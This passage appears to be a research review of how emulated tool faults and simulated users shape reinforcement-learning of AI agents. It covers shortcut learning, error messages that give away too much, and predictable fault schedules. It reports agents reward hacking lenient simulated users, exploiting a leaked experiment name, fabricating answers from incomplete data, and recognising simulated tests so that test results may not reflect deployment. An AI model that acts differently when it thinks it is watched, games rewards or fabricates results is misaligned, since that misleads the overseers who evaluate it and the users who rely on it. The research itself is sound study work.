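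It is less certain what the agent learned. Zeng and colleagues suggest, based on the curves, that it found phrasings for its questions that reliably drew extra hints or favourable answers from DeepSeek-V3.2. Other explanations fit the same curves. For instance, the agent may have come to expect details in the order DeepSeek-V3.2 usually gives them, or stopped asking for things this customer always volunteers. Choosing between these explanations would require comparing early and late conversations, or editing the customer's wording without changing its behaviour.

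In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that language models prompted to act as users often accepted wrong answers or revealed the correct one too early, and that agents learned to exploit this instead of solving the task. This is closer to reward hacking than to a shortcut based on wording, because a designer who read the conversation would object to the reward. In LOGIGEN, the reward depends on the state of the database, so an agent can't earn it just by pleasing the customer. It could still benefit from a customer who reveals too much.

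Wang and colleagues also derive a limit on how much performance can change when real users replace simulated ones:

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max Σ (H − i) δ_i, summed over turns i = 0 to H − 1

J is the agent's expected total reward, R_max is the largest reward in one turn, and H is the number of turns. δ_i measures how far the simulated user's replies at turn i differ from a real user's, on a scale from 0 to 2. Early differences matter more because they affect every later turn.

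This limit is too loose to be useful for differences in style. If a classifier can tell two writers apart with accuracy A, the gap δ between them is at least 2(2A − 1), which is 1.96 when A is 99%. With a gap that large, the formula allows any loss in a conversation of two or more turns. Yet an agent that ignores style would do equally well with both writers. Recognisable wording can cause harm, but how much depends on what the agent has learned to react to.

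What an agent learns from one simulated user can carry over to others, and how well it does so depends partly on the choice of simulator. *MIMESIS* (2026) tested agents with nine simulated users that weren't used in their training. Agents trained with a 9-billion-parameter model built to simulate users scored higher overall with all nine than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user.

### Why a higher temperature helped

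Sun and colleagues found that temperature barely changes a model's signature, yet raising it protected the agent in LOGIGEN. These findings are compatible because a model can stay recognisable while becoming less predictable. It is recognisable if its replies differ from other models' replies, and predictable if its replies to the same request resemble one another.

A model's wording can be varied and still distinctive, just as a person who always uses one of five unusual greetings is easy to recognise even if nobody can guess which will come next. For *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each of 12 models to each of about 5,000 prompts. Judged by the words it used, GPT-4 repeated itself the least of the 12 and was also the least similar to the others.

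The classifier also sees only one reply at a time, so it can't detect that a low-temperature model would give nearly the same reply again. A reinforcement learning agent attempts the same task repeatedly (eight times per task in LOGIGEN's main training runs), so it can learn to rely on a reply that rarely changes.

A small calculation illustrates the possible effect on faults. At temperature T, a model picks an option with a probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the option's probability at temperature 1.0. Suppose an emulator chooses between a wording with "temporarily" and one without it, and at temperature 1.0 it uses the word in 75% of passing faults and 25% of lasting ones. As before, the two kinds of fault are equally common, and the rule "wait, retry once, then switch" is right 90% of the time.

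| Emulator's temperature | "Temporarily" in passing faults | "Temporarily" in lasting faults | Word-reading rule is right | Retry rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 75% | 25% | 75% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | 90% |

At 0.1, the odds of three to one become 3¹⁰ to one, or 59,049 to one. A mild preference has turned into an almost perfect cue, and the word-reading rule has become the better one to learn. The emulator has the same preferences at all three temperatures. (The calculation treats each wording as a single choice, whereas a real model picks one token at a time.)

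A low temperature strengthens a cue when the emulator's most likely wording differs between the fault kinds, and weakens it when that wording is the same. For example, if the emulator uses "temporarily" in 80% of passing faults and 60% of lasting ones at temperature 1.0, then at 0.1 it will use the word in at least 98% of both, making the word nearly useless for telling them apart.

Raising the temperature also has limits as a remedy. It makes the emulator's wording more varied, but it doesn't supply phrases that another model or a human programmer would use. Zeng and colleagues regard it as a first step and suggest simulators built on different models as a next step.

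### Noticing that the whole episode is simulated

Some of an emulator's habits, such as putting Markdown around a JSON message, appear in every reply. They can't help an agent choose between retrying and switching tools, because they accompany both kinds of fault, but they can reveal that no real tool is there. This is a separate problem from the shortcut. An agent that recognises a simulation may recover properly during a test and do something else in deployment, so its test results would be misleading.

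Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how easily a model can spot emulated tools. At OpenAI, they used about 120,000 records of employees working with the coding agent Codex. For each test, they took the start of a real session and had a newer agent continue it, with GPT-5.4 writing the tools' replies. Another copy of GPT-5.4 then read the real and simulated continuations in random order and had to pick the real one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the simulated one half the time.

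With a basic emulator, it chose the simulated continuation only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the emulator the record of the original session, the project's code as it stood at the time, a searchable database of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The two continuations also came from different agents, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which could have made some of them easier to tell apart. But both conditions had this difference, so nearly all the improvement must have come from better tool replies.

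The original session records also let the emulator reproduce outages and lost connections that had actually happened. In fault training, however, a trainer usually wants failures that never occurred. With no original to copy, the emulator may produce faults that are easier to spot than the 49.5% suggests.

Features other than tool replies can also expose a test. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 classify whole sessions as tests or ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the sessions from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited the tasks themselves, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py, which even perfectly realistic error messages would not disguise.

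The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between two sources of a model's awareness that it is being tested: the task and the environment, which includes the tools' replies. Souly, Kirk and colleagues found that the tool replies could look obviously fake in Petri, an open-source program in which a language model plays both the user and the tools. They then built a more realistic version and used it to re-create ordinary coding tasks from their own staff's records. Given one real and one re-created session, the best model they tested identified the simulation 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

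Access to real materials helped in similar work by Anthropic, though less completely. A judging model picked the simulated coding session as more realistic than the real one in 4.6% of comparisons, and in 32.8% when the simulator had real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The tasks in those sessions were designed to tempt the agent into reward hacking, so they may have looked suspicious themselves.

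In all these experiments, models were asked to look for signs of simulation. Agents busy with a task seem to mention such signs less often. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous robot tasks. Their visible reasoning showed a suspicion of being tested in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of episodes in which they controlled a simulated robot step by step. The models rarely remarked that the robot's surroundings were simulated, although the camera images were not photorealistic. They may have noticed more than they wrote down. Very little of the GPT models' reasoning was visible, so the rates come mostly from other models.

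An agent can also notice a simulation without suspecting a test. *Trilemma* (2026) counts these cases separately and finds that agents mostly recognise the simulation by a clock that moves forward with each tool call. An agent could recognise a fault emulator in the same way if an outage lasted for a set number of calls instead of a set length of time.

It is unclear how much recognizing a test changes what agents do. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The two other open-weight models differed in the same direction, but suspicion did not appear to affect outcomes systematically. The gap could arise because more blatant hazards prompt both suspicion and caution.

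For fault recovery, recognizing the emulator would matter most in training that mixes emulated and real tools. The agent could then use the emulator's style to tell which kind of tool it was dealing with, and learn a separate rule for each. It might trust the word "temporarily" when a message is in the emulator's style, and otherwise wait, retry and switch. Such an agent would cope well with real outages, but a developer who tested it only on the emulator would be measuring a rule that it never uses in deployment.

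## Error messages that explain too much

Emulators can differ from real tools in both the wording and the content of their error messages. A failing server often returns a bare status code, a stack trace (a list of the function calls in progress when it crashed) or nothing at all. A language model asked to simulate a failure often writes an overly tidy message with the cause, the rule the call broke and the remedy. An agent trained on such messages can do well by following their advice, and may never learn to diagnose a failure without it.

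Suppose the travel agent tries to move booking QX7K2M to Thursday, and the airline refuses because the fare does not allow date changes. These invented replies report the same failure.

| Source | What the travel agent reads |
|---|---|
| Real tool | `{"error": "REBOOK_FAILED", "ref": "8f3a11c"}` |
| Emulator | `{"error": "FARE_NOT_CHANGEABLE", "message": "Booking QX7K2M could not be moved because Light fares do not allow date changes. The Tuesday flight is still confirmed. Upgrade the ticket to a Flex fare with upgrade_fare, then try again."}` |

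The emulator's message saves the agent a good deal of work.

| What the emulator's message gives away | What the agent would have to do with the bare code |
|---|---|
| The cause is the fare | Retry once in case of an outage, check the booking code, check that Thursday's flight has seats |
| Light fares do not allow date changes | Find the fare conditions and read them |
| The Tuesday flight is still confirmed | Look up the reservation again |
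| An upgrade will solve the problem | Search its tools for one that changes the fare |

(The advice leaves out the price of the upgrade, so an agent that simply obeys may spend the customer's money without asking.)

The problem with the word "temporarily" was one of wording, but in an over-tidy message the content c alone is enough to identify the fault kind k. P_train(k | c) is close to 1 for the true kind, and rewording the message would not change that. The advice in the message is correct, and an agent is right to follow it, but "do what the message advises" is a shortcut if it works only because every failure in training comes with its remedy. Some real services return helpful explanations, and an agent should be able to use them, but it also needs to cope without them.

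### The lunch-break clash

Simia-RL is the best-known case of an emulator whose explanations seem to have helped. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on synthetic examples, then continued with reinforcement learning in two separate runs. One run used the real environment of OfficeBench, a benchmark of office tasks in applications such as Word, Excel, calendars and email. In the other, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini wrote the tools' replies. Both agents trained on tasks with one application and were tested on tasks with two or three.

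| Agent | Two applications (%) | Three applications (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| After training in the real environment | 60.8 | 28.6 |
| After training in simulation | 64.7 | 34.5 |

Simulation added about seven points on each set of tasks, while the real environment added 3.0 and 1.3. To explain the difference, Li and colleagues describe a case in which the real environment returned only a short, fixed failure message. The emulator's message identified a clash with a lunch break, and the agent adjusted its plan and earned the reward.

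The prompt encouraged such explanations. It instructed o4-mini to write an observation "explaining success or failure" and included the data behind the task, so the emulator had plenty of detail to use.

One reading of these results is that rich feedback gives a weak agent something to learn from. Another is that it leaves diagnosis untrained. Both are plausible because of how the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), assigns credit. The agent attempts each task several times, 16 in this case, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward R_i with the rewards of the whole group:

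A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

The advantage A_i determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of the actions in attempt i. Here the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean and the agent learns nothing from the task.

Imagine a weak agent and a stronger one that both face the rebooking failure. The success counts below are invented.

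| Agent and message | Successes out of 16 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent, bare code | 0 | none occur | 0 |
| Weak agent, full explanation | 4 | +1.7 | −0.6 |
| Stronger agent, bare code | 4 | +1.7 | −0.6 |
| Stronger agent, full explanation | 16 | 0 | none occur |

The weak agent learns only when it gets the explanation, and then it learns how to carry out a remedy, such as upgrading a fare and rebooking in the right order. The stronger agent succeeds with the bare error code when it happens to look up the fare conditions, so training reinforces the lookup. With the full explanation, it always succeeds, so the lookup brings no extra reward.

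How much explanation an agent needs depends on what it can already do. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested agents on the operating system's ordinary "permission denied" error for a file, which does not include the remedy. They first blocked agents from changing the file's permissions. When they lifted the block, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct recovery rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 0% to 4.2%. An explanation might have helped the smaller model get started, but DeepSeek-V4 needed one much less.

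The Simia agent was closer in size to the Llama model, so its gains fit the idea that weak agents need hints. The earlier comparison by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also fits this idea, because agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned more from written diagnoses than from a fixed error string.

The OfficeBench scores count against the most pessimistic view of rich feedback. The agent trained in simulation beat the one trained in the real environment, even though the tests used the benchmark's own tasks, without o4-mini's explanations. But a score for completed tasks does not show how often calls failed or whether the agent found the cause. An agent could gain seven points by getting better at ordinary office work and still be unable to recover from an unexplained error. The two training runs may also have differed in other ways. In simulation, o4-mini also wrote the replies to successful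 calls and judged whether each attempt deserved the reward.

A cleaner comparison would change only the error messages. Two copies of the same agent would train on the same tasks with the same faults and rewards, but one would get full explanations and the other only error codes. Both would then be tested with each kind of message, on faults they could diagnose with the available tools. If explanations help an agent learn to recover from faults, the copy trained on them should do at least as well as the other when both get only codes. If explanations keep it from learning to diagnose faults, it should do well with explanations, do worse than the other copy with codes, and make fewer lookups before attempting a repair. A third copy, whose explanations became shorter during training, would show whether an agent can get help early and still learn to diagnose faults later.

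### Hints by design in LOGIGEN

Some developers make their errors tidy on purpose. LOGIGEN, the source of the experiment with simulated customers, runs its tools on a real database. Zeng and colleagues intercept the database's raw errors and convert them into a standard format:

error = {code, message, violated_rule, hint}

They want agents to correct themselves reliably, and think this requires "actionable feedback instead of cryptic system errors". The tool descriptions also list in advance which conditions will make a call fail.

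A language model prepared these errors before training, and no emulator writes them during training. The model turned each written company policy into database triggers, which contain the error messages. A trigger is a rule that the database checks whenever someone changes a record.

Zeng and colleagues give the example of a booking system for business travel. For each flight, the agent must record whether the booking needs a manager's approval. This depends on the employee's rank, the price, the company's spending limit and how soon the flight leaves, so the agent should look up several records first. If it skips this and wrongly records that no approval is needed, the error message gives the correct entry: "Set approval_status = PENDING".

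Cancellations work in a similar way. The agent has to calculate the refund, which is the full price soon after booking and half the price later. If it submits the wrong amount, the error message includes the right one. An agent could therefore enter any figure, read the correct amount and submit that.

The reward penalizes each call that breaks a rule, even in an attempt that succeeds, so the agent has a reason to work out the refund before making the call instead of guessing. But this penalty trains the agent to avoid errors, not to recover from them. Once an error occurs, the message supplies the answer, and the agent gets no practice at finding it. Some triggers reveal less. If the agent tries to cancel a flight after ticketing, it learns only that this is impossible and has to decide what to do next.

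An agent trained with tidy errors can still make large gains. The 32-billion-parameter LOGIGEN agent scored 79.5% on τ²-Bench, compared with 40.7% for the model it started from. The experiments did not include an agent trained without the hints, so it is unknown how much the hints contributed.

### Leaks through small details

A simulator can also give away the answer without explaining anything. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has agents design drones and use a limited number of test flights to work out what makes the drones survive. Ordinary code runs the simulation. When one agent requested the list of available actions, the reply included a field called `experiment_name` with the value `deployment_zone_trap_env_shift`. The agent correctly inferred that conditions would change between the test flights and the final mission, which it was supposed to discover from data.

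The leak affected 13 models. Each model repeated the hidden name in 20% to 62% of its final reports. Drone survival in those trials averaged 18.5 percentage points higher than after Chen and colleagues removed the name. Something else may have contributed to the gap. With the leak, 94% of GLM-5.1's drones survived, more than the 78% to 85% that the researchers calculate for the best possible designs.

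These agents used the clue during a test, although no training had rewarded them for it. Reinforcement learning would strengthen the habit if the field kept predicting the right action. A fault emulator is especially likely to create such fields because its prompt usually includes the fault kind. If told to simulate a short outage, it might add `"fault_type": "transient"` to the reply, or invent a reference number such as `timeout-sim-03`. The rest of the message could be as terse as a real server's, and the agent would still have a clue that it should retry.

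One possible defence is to have the emulator reason about what to withhold before it replies, as in the search simulations in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. There, the emulator's prompt contains the answer the agent is looking for and an instruction not to leak it. In one published example, the agent searched for something unrelated to the answer. In its written reasoning, the emulator noted the mismatch and checked that the search results would not reveal the answer by accident.

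The example comes from an analysis of 129 pieces of reasoning, 32 of them about searches, taken from selected demonstrations. It shows that an emulator can check for leaks, but not how often it misses one. A fault emulator could use a similar instruction to return only information that a failing server could have. For instance, it would not reveal that an outage was going to last, even though it had that information.

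The emulator could also have leaked information in the tool-server training that produced the large gain on MCPMark, because its instructions included the final state that counted as success. We can't tell from the agent's gains on real tools whether it would have learned more about diagnosis from an emulator given less information.

### Faults without a message

Some failures give no sign that anything has gone wrong, not even an error code, and a training set of tidy error messages leaves them out. Kaynar and colleagues studied failures both with and without visible signs by running four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. They used nine types of fault, some from the operating system or the server and some injected by their own code. Two of the types produced very different behaviour.

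| Fault | Correct answer (%) | Fabricated answer (%) | Honest failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete but plausible data | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Permission denied | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |

A fabricated answer here is a wrong or unsupported result that the agent presents as fact. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. An honest failure is a report that the data is unavailable, or no answer at all. The 38.3% figure probably understates the problem, because the incomplete-data fault happened to leave the reply unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

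Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of the tool's reply caused the fabrication by keeping the point of failure the same and varying only what the agent read. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial. The difference between partial data and denial was large for DeepSeek-V4 (25% against 0%) but small for Llama-3.1-8B (37% against 33%).

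The agents rarely seemed to notice that data was missing or damaged. In 91% of the runs where a fault returned such data, they repeated the call at most once. Adding an instruction never to invent values reduced fabrication after a permission error from 15% to 6%, but did not reduce it with incomplete data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that believes its data is complete has no reason to think the instruction applies. Reasoning before acting did help, as fabrication with incomplete data rose to 52% when the researchers removed that step.

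This study tested existing models and did not train any on emulated faults, so it cannot show that training on tidy faults makes agents worse at spotting incomplete data. It does show that spotting incomplete data takes a skill that agents do not practice by following error messages.

An emulator can easily remove the need for that skill. In the altered booking reply at the start of the report, the flight and fare were null, and a note explained that the flight service had timed out. Without the note, the agent would have to notice the empty fields and decide whether to try again. A harder fault would leave no fields empty. For example, if three people are travelling and the lookup returns only two names, the agent may move two of them to Thursday and leave the third on Tuesday's flight. It could catch the mistake by comparing the names with the number of tickets on the booking, but if every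 fault in training came with an error message, it has had no reason to learn to check.

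## Faults that come and go on a predictable schedule

An agent can learn a shortcut from an emulator without reading the emulator's messages. If the first call of every episode fails and the second always works, the best response to any error is to repeat the call. The travel agent would do well in such training, but in deployment it would keep resubmitting a reservation code that does not exist.

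The chance that the next call fails, given everything that has happened so far, describes the timing of faults:

λ_t = P(k_t ≠ none | h_t, a_t)

Here t counts the agent's calls, and h, a and k are again the history, the call and the fault kind. If λ_t is the same at every step, the history doesn't help the agent predict the next fault. A timing cue is anything in the history that shifts λ_t, such as the step number, the number of faults so far or the result of the last call.

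Real tools have timing cues too. A server that failed a second ago is more likely than usual to fail now, because outages tend to last longer than a second. A model could learn three timing patterns from training as shortcuts, and each pattern can occur without the others.

| Regularity | What the agent can predict | What the travel agent could wrongly learn |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The step at which a fault comes | Check the first lookup carefully and trust every later reply |
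| Run length | How many calls fail in a row | Keep calling, because the third try always works |
| Clearing | Whether a retry ends the fault at all | Repeat every failed call and never look for another tool |

### One fault, always at the first call

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) fixes all three. It takes 199 single-turn tasks from five tool-use benchmarks and alters them in 22 ways. Sixteen alterations change what the agent sees before it acts, for example by adding typos to the user's request or a second tool with the same name. The other six are runtime faults: a timeout, a rate limit, rejected credentials, a server error, unreadable JSON, and a reply that doesn't match the tool's declared format. Across 21 models, typos and rewordings lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, while runtime faults lowered it by about 30.

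These runtime faults come from code rather than an emulator. The code intercepts the model's first tool call, returns a fixed error string and gives the model another turn. The model earns full credit for a correct call on that turn and nothing for giving up or making a wrong call. Zhou and colleagues always use the first call so that every model meets the fault at the same point, which separates the effect of the error type from the effect of its position. This makes sense for comparing error types, but because the fault always clears, the same response is correct in all six cases.

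For some of the errors, an immediate retry would be strange with a real service. The 401 error means that the credentials are "invalid or expired", so sending them again should fail. The rate-limit error means that there were too many calls in the current minute, so the agent should wait. A reply in the wrong format suggests that the provider has changed the tool, which a second call won't undo. In the benchmark, all of these problems disappear immediately, and an agent that told the user the login had expired would get no credit.

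The scores differ sharply by error. Qwen3-8B scored 67.3% without faults and 66.8% after a timeout, so it almost always tried again. After rejected credentials (a 401 error), it scored 3.5%. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 62.3% after a timeout and 9.5% after rejected credentials. The models may have been confused by the 401 error, or they may have understood it and sensibly declined to repeat a call the service had refused, but the benchmark counts both as failures.

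An agent that repeated its first call after every error, without reading the message, would score exactly the same as it would with no faults. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the agent diagnosed the faults or just retried. A test can show this only if the correct response varies from one fault to another.

Recording more than the final score also helps. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* separately logs whether the agent treated the reply as a problem, whether its next action differed from the failed one, and whether the task ended in the same state as a run without faults. It also logs three or more calls in a row to the same tool, which helps detect blind retrying.

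In a side experiment with a 3-billion-parameter agent, Zhou and colleagues let the timeout recur on retries, up to three times, and recovery fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. The agent scored 63.8% without faults, so after a single timeout it recovered on about three quarters of the tasks it could do. If it had recovered from each of three timeouts at that rate, it would have scored about 27%. Its actual score of 14.6% suggests that it became less likely to retry as the timeouts mounted, which is reasonable in a long outage but lowers the score here.

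### Persistence without practice

Zhou and colleagues also trained an agent on altered tasks, an approach known as domain randomization. They took ToolRL, an existing reinforcement learning recipe for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and replaced its roughly 4,000 clean examples with altered ones. They used only the 16 alterations that change what the agent sees beforehand, and left out runtime faults. Yet runtime faults lowered the accuracy of the resulting agent, ToolRL-DR, by 23.1 points, compared with 31.5 for the original ToolRL agent.

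Their explanation is that the agent became more persistent. Failed runs fell from 808 to 702. Runs that failed because the agent made no further tool call fell from 380 (47.0% of failures) to about 240 (34.2%), while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462, as the agent tried again more often and got some of the extra attempts wrong.

The results for each error support this reading.

| Fault at the first call | ToolRL (%) | ToolRL-DR (%) |
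|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 47.7 | 54.8 |
| Rate limit | 7.0 | 19.1 |
| Rejected credentials | 10.6 | 21.6 |
| Server error | 33.7 | 47.2 |
| Unreadable JSON | 56.8 | 59.3 |
| Reply in the wrong format | 38.2 | 45.2 |

Accuracy rose after every kind of error, and doubled after rejected credentials. Two of the three largest gains came after the rate limit and the rejected credentials, where an immediate retry makes little sense outside the benchmark. This suggests that the agent did not become better at diagnosis, which should have made it more selective about when to repeat a call.

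This persistence can't be a timing shortcut, because the agent never encountered a runtime fault in training. But Zhou and colleagues suggest training on episodes that include error replies, with a reward that takes retries into account. If such training kept the benchmark's schedule, with one fault that always clears, it would create a timing shortcut by teaching the agent to retry everything.

### Retry, switch or stop

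A team at Amazon designed a set of episodes in which retrying is sometimes wrong. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, point out that an agent which retries indiscriminately can look robust if the faults happen to clear, while a sensible agent can look bad if they happen to persist. They object that AgentRobustBench tests runtime faults only with a single one at the first call. Their own framework adds faults to existing benchmarks and decides in advance what each episode will require:

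- In a retry episode, no tool is permanently down, so the agent can succeed by trying again.
- In a switch episode, one tool is blocked throughout, and the agent has to reach the same information through another.
- In an impossible episode, every route to the goal is blocked, and the agent should stop and hand the case to a person.

Tools that aren't blocked also fail at random. Each call to one has a 0.60 probability of being clean, a 0.26 probability of an explicit error, such as a timeout, and a 0.14 probability of a silent error, such as an out-of-date order status in a normal-looking reply. Chen and colleagues describe these rates as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how often real services fail.

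The researchers tested seven models on ten sets of tasks. In 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, scores fell when faults were present, by as much as 46.7 points. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 937 retail customer-service tasks and tested it on 402 others.

Some agents also had a block of notes in the prompt, which Chen and colleagues call Bayesian Tool Memory. The notes list alternative tools, rules such as retrying a failed tool at least once, and statistics on how often episodes ended well after each kind of error. The reinforcement learning runs always used the notes, but the researchers could remove them for the test.

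| Agent | No faults (%) | Faults, original tools (%) | Faults, five extra tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no notes | 64.3 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| Untrained, with notes | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
| Trained, notes removed | 64.5 | 26.4 | 38.8 |
| Trained, with notes | 63.9 | 40.8 | 45.5 |

The notes helped more than the training. Training alone added 6.3 points with the original tools, and training combined with the notes added 20.7. Without notes for the new domain, the trained agent gained 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on BFCL. Each trained agent comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences could be luck.

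The statistics in the notes are a timing cue that the researchers give the agent, since they come from episodes in the same simulator. On their own they helped little, raising the untrained agent's score on all 1,339 tasks from 23.2% to 24.9%, while the rules and the list of alternatives raised it to 33.7%. Adding statistics that started out uninformative, and that the system updated after each test episode, raised the 33.7% to 40.8%. Learning how one set of tools tends to fail is useful and would be legitimate with real tools, but the same statistics would mislead an agent whose tools failed in a different pattern.

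BENCH2ROBUST doesn't reward agents for stopping when a task is impossible. The underlying benchmarks give no credit for this, and Chen and colleagues chose not to add any because it might teach agents to quit too early. A completed task earns up to 1, and an uncompleted one earns up to 0.3, depending on how many of the required actions the agent took, so an impossible episode can earn only partial credit. During training, the rate at which the agent handed cases over rose from 23.7% to 33.3% after impossible episodes were introduced, but the researchers don't claim that it learned when to stop. Their main tests score only episodes that the agent can complete, so the results are evidence about retrying and switching rather than stopping.

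### The third try that cannot fail

Even this more careful design contains a regularity that an agent could exploit. BENCH2ROBUST allows at most two random failures in a row on the same tool, so that bad luck doesn't make an episode hopeless. Suppose the travel agent trains under these settings. Its lookup tool times out, the agent tries again, and the tool returns a server error. During training, the cap guarantees that a third call won't fail at random, but the agent has no such guarantee in deployment.

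| Source of the two failures | Chance that the third call is clean |
|---|---|
| BENCH2ROBUST, tool not blocked | 100% |
| Independent faults at the same rate | 60% |
| A lasting outage | Close to 0 |

In training, a third failure in a row would prove that the tool is blocked, so an agent that tries three times and then switches would never abandon a working tool or stay with a blocked one. If each call failed independently with probability 0.4, the same agent would give up on a working tool 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). During an outage of several minutes, it would use up its three tries in seconds. BENCH2ROBUST draws faults call by call, so waiting makes no difference and the agent has no reason to learn to wait.

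An episode can also contain at most five random failures, or two in the first two of the five training phases. Once an episode reaches its limit, every later call to an unblocked tool is clean, so the agent can trust the results.

The reward penalizes repeated calls, but not enough to remove the incentive to make them. A third identical call halves the reward, and a fourth reduces it to zero. In an episode of up to 12 turns, completing the task with the halved reward still earns 0.5, while an uncompleted task earns at most 0.3. If the third call is certain to work, the agent gains by making it unless it has another working tool.

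The wording of the error messages could make it unnecessary for an agent to count failures. The algorithm returns a "blocked response" for blocked tools, separate from the messages for random failures. Chen and colleagues list the replies for all nine kinds of random failure, including a 30-second timeout and an HTTP 429 error, but not the text of the blocked response. If that text is distinctive, an agent can recognise a blocked tool at the first call and switch without diagnosing the fault. If it looks like an ordinary server error, the agent has to infer the block from repeated failures, and the limit of two becomes more useful.

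Nobody has shown that an agent learned any of this. Any given pair of calls to a working tool has about a 7% chance of returning two explicit errors, so an agent would meet the situation fairly often over thousands of episodes. Chen and colleagues tested their trained agent, with notes, under looser limits of three failures in a row and seven per episode. Its score fell from 43.8% to 41.8%, while the untrained agent's went from 21.6% to 21.9%. An agent that depended heavily on the third try should have lost more. But three explicit errors in a row have less than a 2% chance of occurring, and both limits changed together, so the test could easily miss a modest dependence.

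The held-out retail tasks don't settle the matter, because the same program produced their faults.

Retrying is also safer in BENCH2ROBUST than it often is with real services. After an explicit error, the simulated call has never taken effect, so repeating it can't do anything twice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. A real booking system may charge the customer's card and then time out before it confirms. An agent that has only seen harmless timeouts has had no reason to check the booking before paying again.

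### When a language model picks the moment

In both benchmarks, code determines when to insert a fault. A trainer can instead leave the timing to the emulator, with an instruction such as "make about 30% of calls fail". Nobody seems to have directly measured the schedules that emulators then produce, but experiments on random sampling suggest that they would be easy to predict.

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models to draw random values from 15 distributions. When each draw was a separate request, ten of the models failed the statistical test on every distribution. On a yes-or-no draw with a 70% chance of yes, eight models missed the target by about 0.3, the same error as always answering yes. An emulator that behaved this way and decided separately at each call whether to fail might never fail, even if the trainer had asked for failures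 on 30% of calls.

Models also choose some positions more often than others. Zhao and colleagues told six models to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and 4.5% at A, while GPT-4o put 46.8% at B. An emulator that must place one fault in a four-step booking may likewise choose one step more often than the others, and the agent could learn to be careful only at that step.

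Language models can describe a distribution accurately and still fail to sample from it, according to earlier work summarized in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026). In a security example from *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told three Gemini models to inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't guess which. An attacker who learned the models' habits and chose the least-guarded server would succeed 96.6% to 99.9% of the time, against 75% if the choice were random. In their other sampling tests, raising the temperature did not fix the bias.

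An emulator usually has the earlier calls and replies in its input, which changes the pattern. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for random digits while showing it all its previous draws. Each digit came up about equally often overall, but the model tended to move away from the values it had just given. When it could see only its last draw, the sequence became strongly periodic.

Older studies of coin tosses support this. People who make up a sequence switch between heads and tails about 60% of the time, while a fair coin would switch half the time. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) compared models with people and found that models often switched even more and produced too few long runs. At temperature 0, GPT-4 often just alternated.

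This habit would make retrying after a fault look more effective than it is. If an emulator fails 30% of calls overall but only 10% of those that come right after a fault, a retry works 90% of the time, compared with 70% if the faults were independent. In a real outage, a call that follows a failure is more likely than usual to fail. The agent would learn to expect quick recoveries because the emulator's imitation of randomness spaces faults too evenly.

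The number of faults per episode may also vary too little. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) found that GPT-4's sequences of coin tosses matched the requested rate closely, but differed from one another less than real tosses would. Suppose an emulator has to fail a fifth of the calls in ten-call episodes. With independent faults, only 30% of episodes would contain exactly two. If nearly all of the emulator's episodes had two, the agent could stop watching for faults after the second, just as it could in the early phases of BENCH2ROBUST.

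These habits can also change with the language of the prompt. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several models' coin tosses were nearly fair when the prompt was in one language but heavily favoured one side in another. Translating or rewording a prompt could therefore change an emulator's fault schedule without the trainer noticing.

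All of these experiments used digits, coins and quiz answers, and other factors may affect whether an emulator makes a booking system fail. But a trainer has little reason to rely on the emulator to choose faults, since a program can draw each fault at random and pass it to the emulator as an instruction. Gu and colleagues found that strong models can turn a random number they are given into a sample from a simple distribution, so their difficulty is in producing the randomness.

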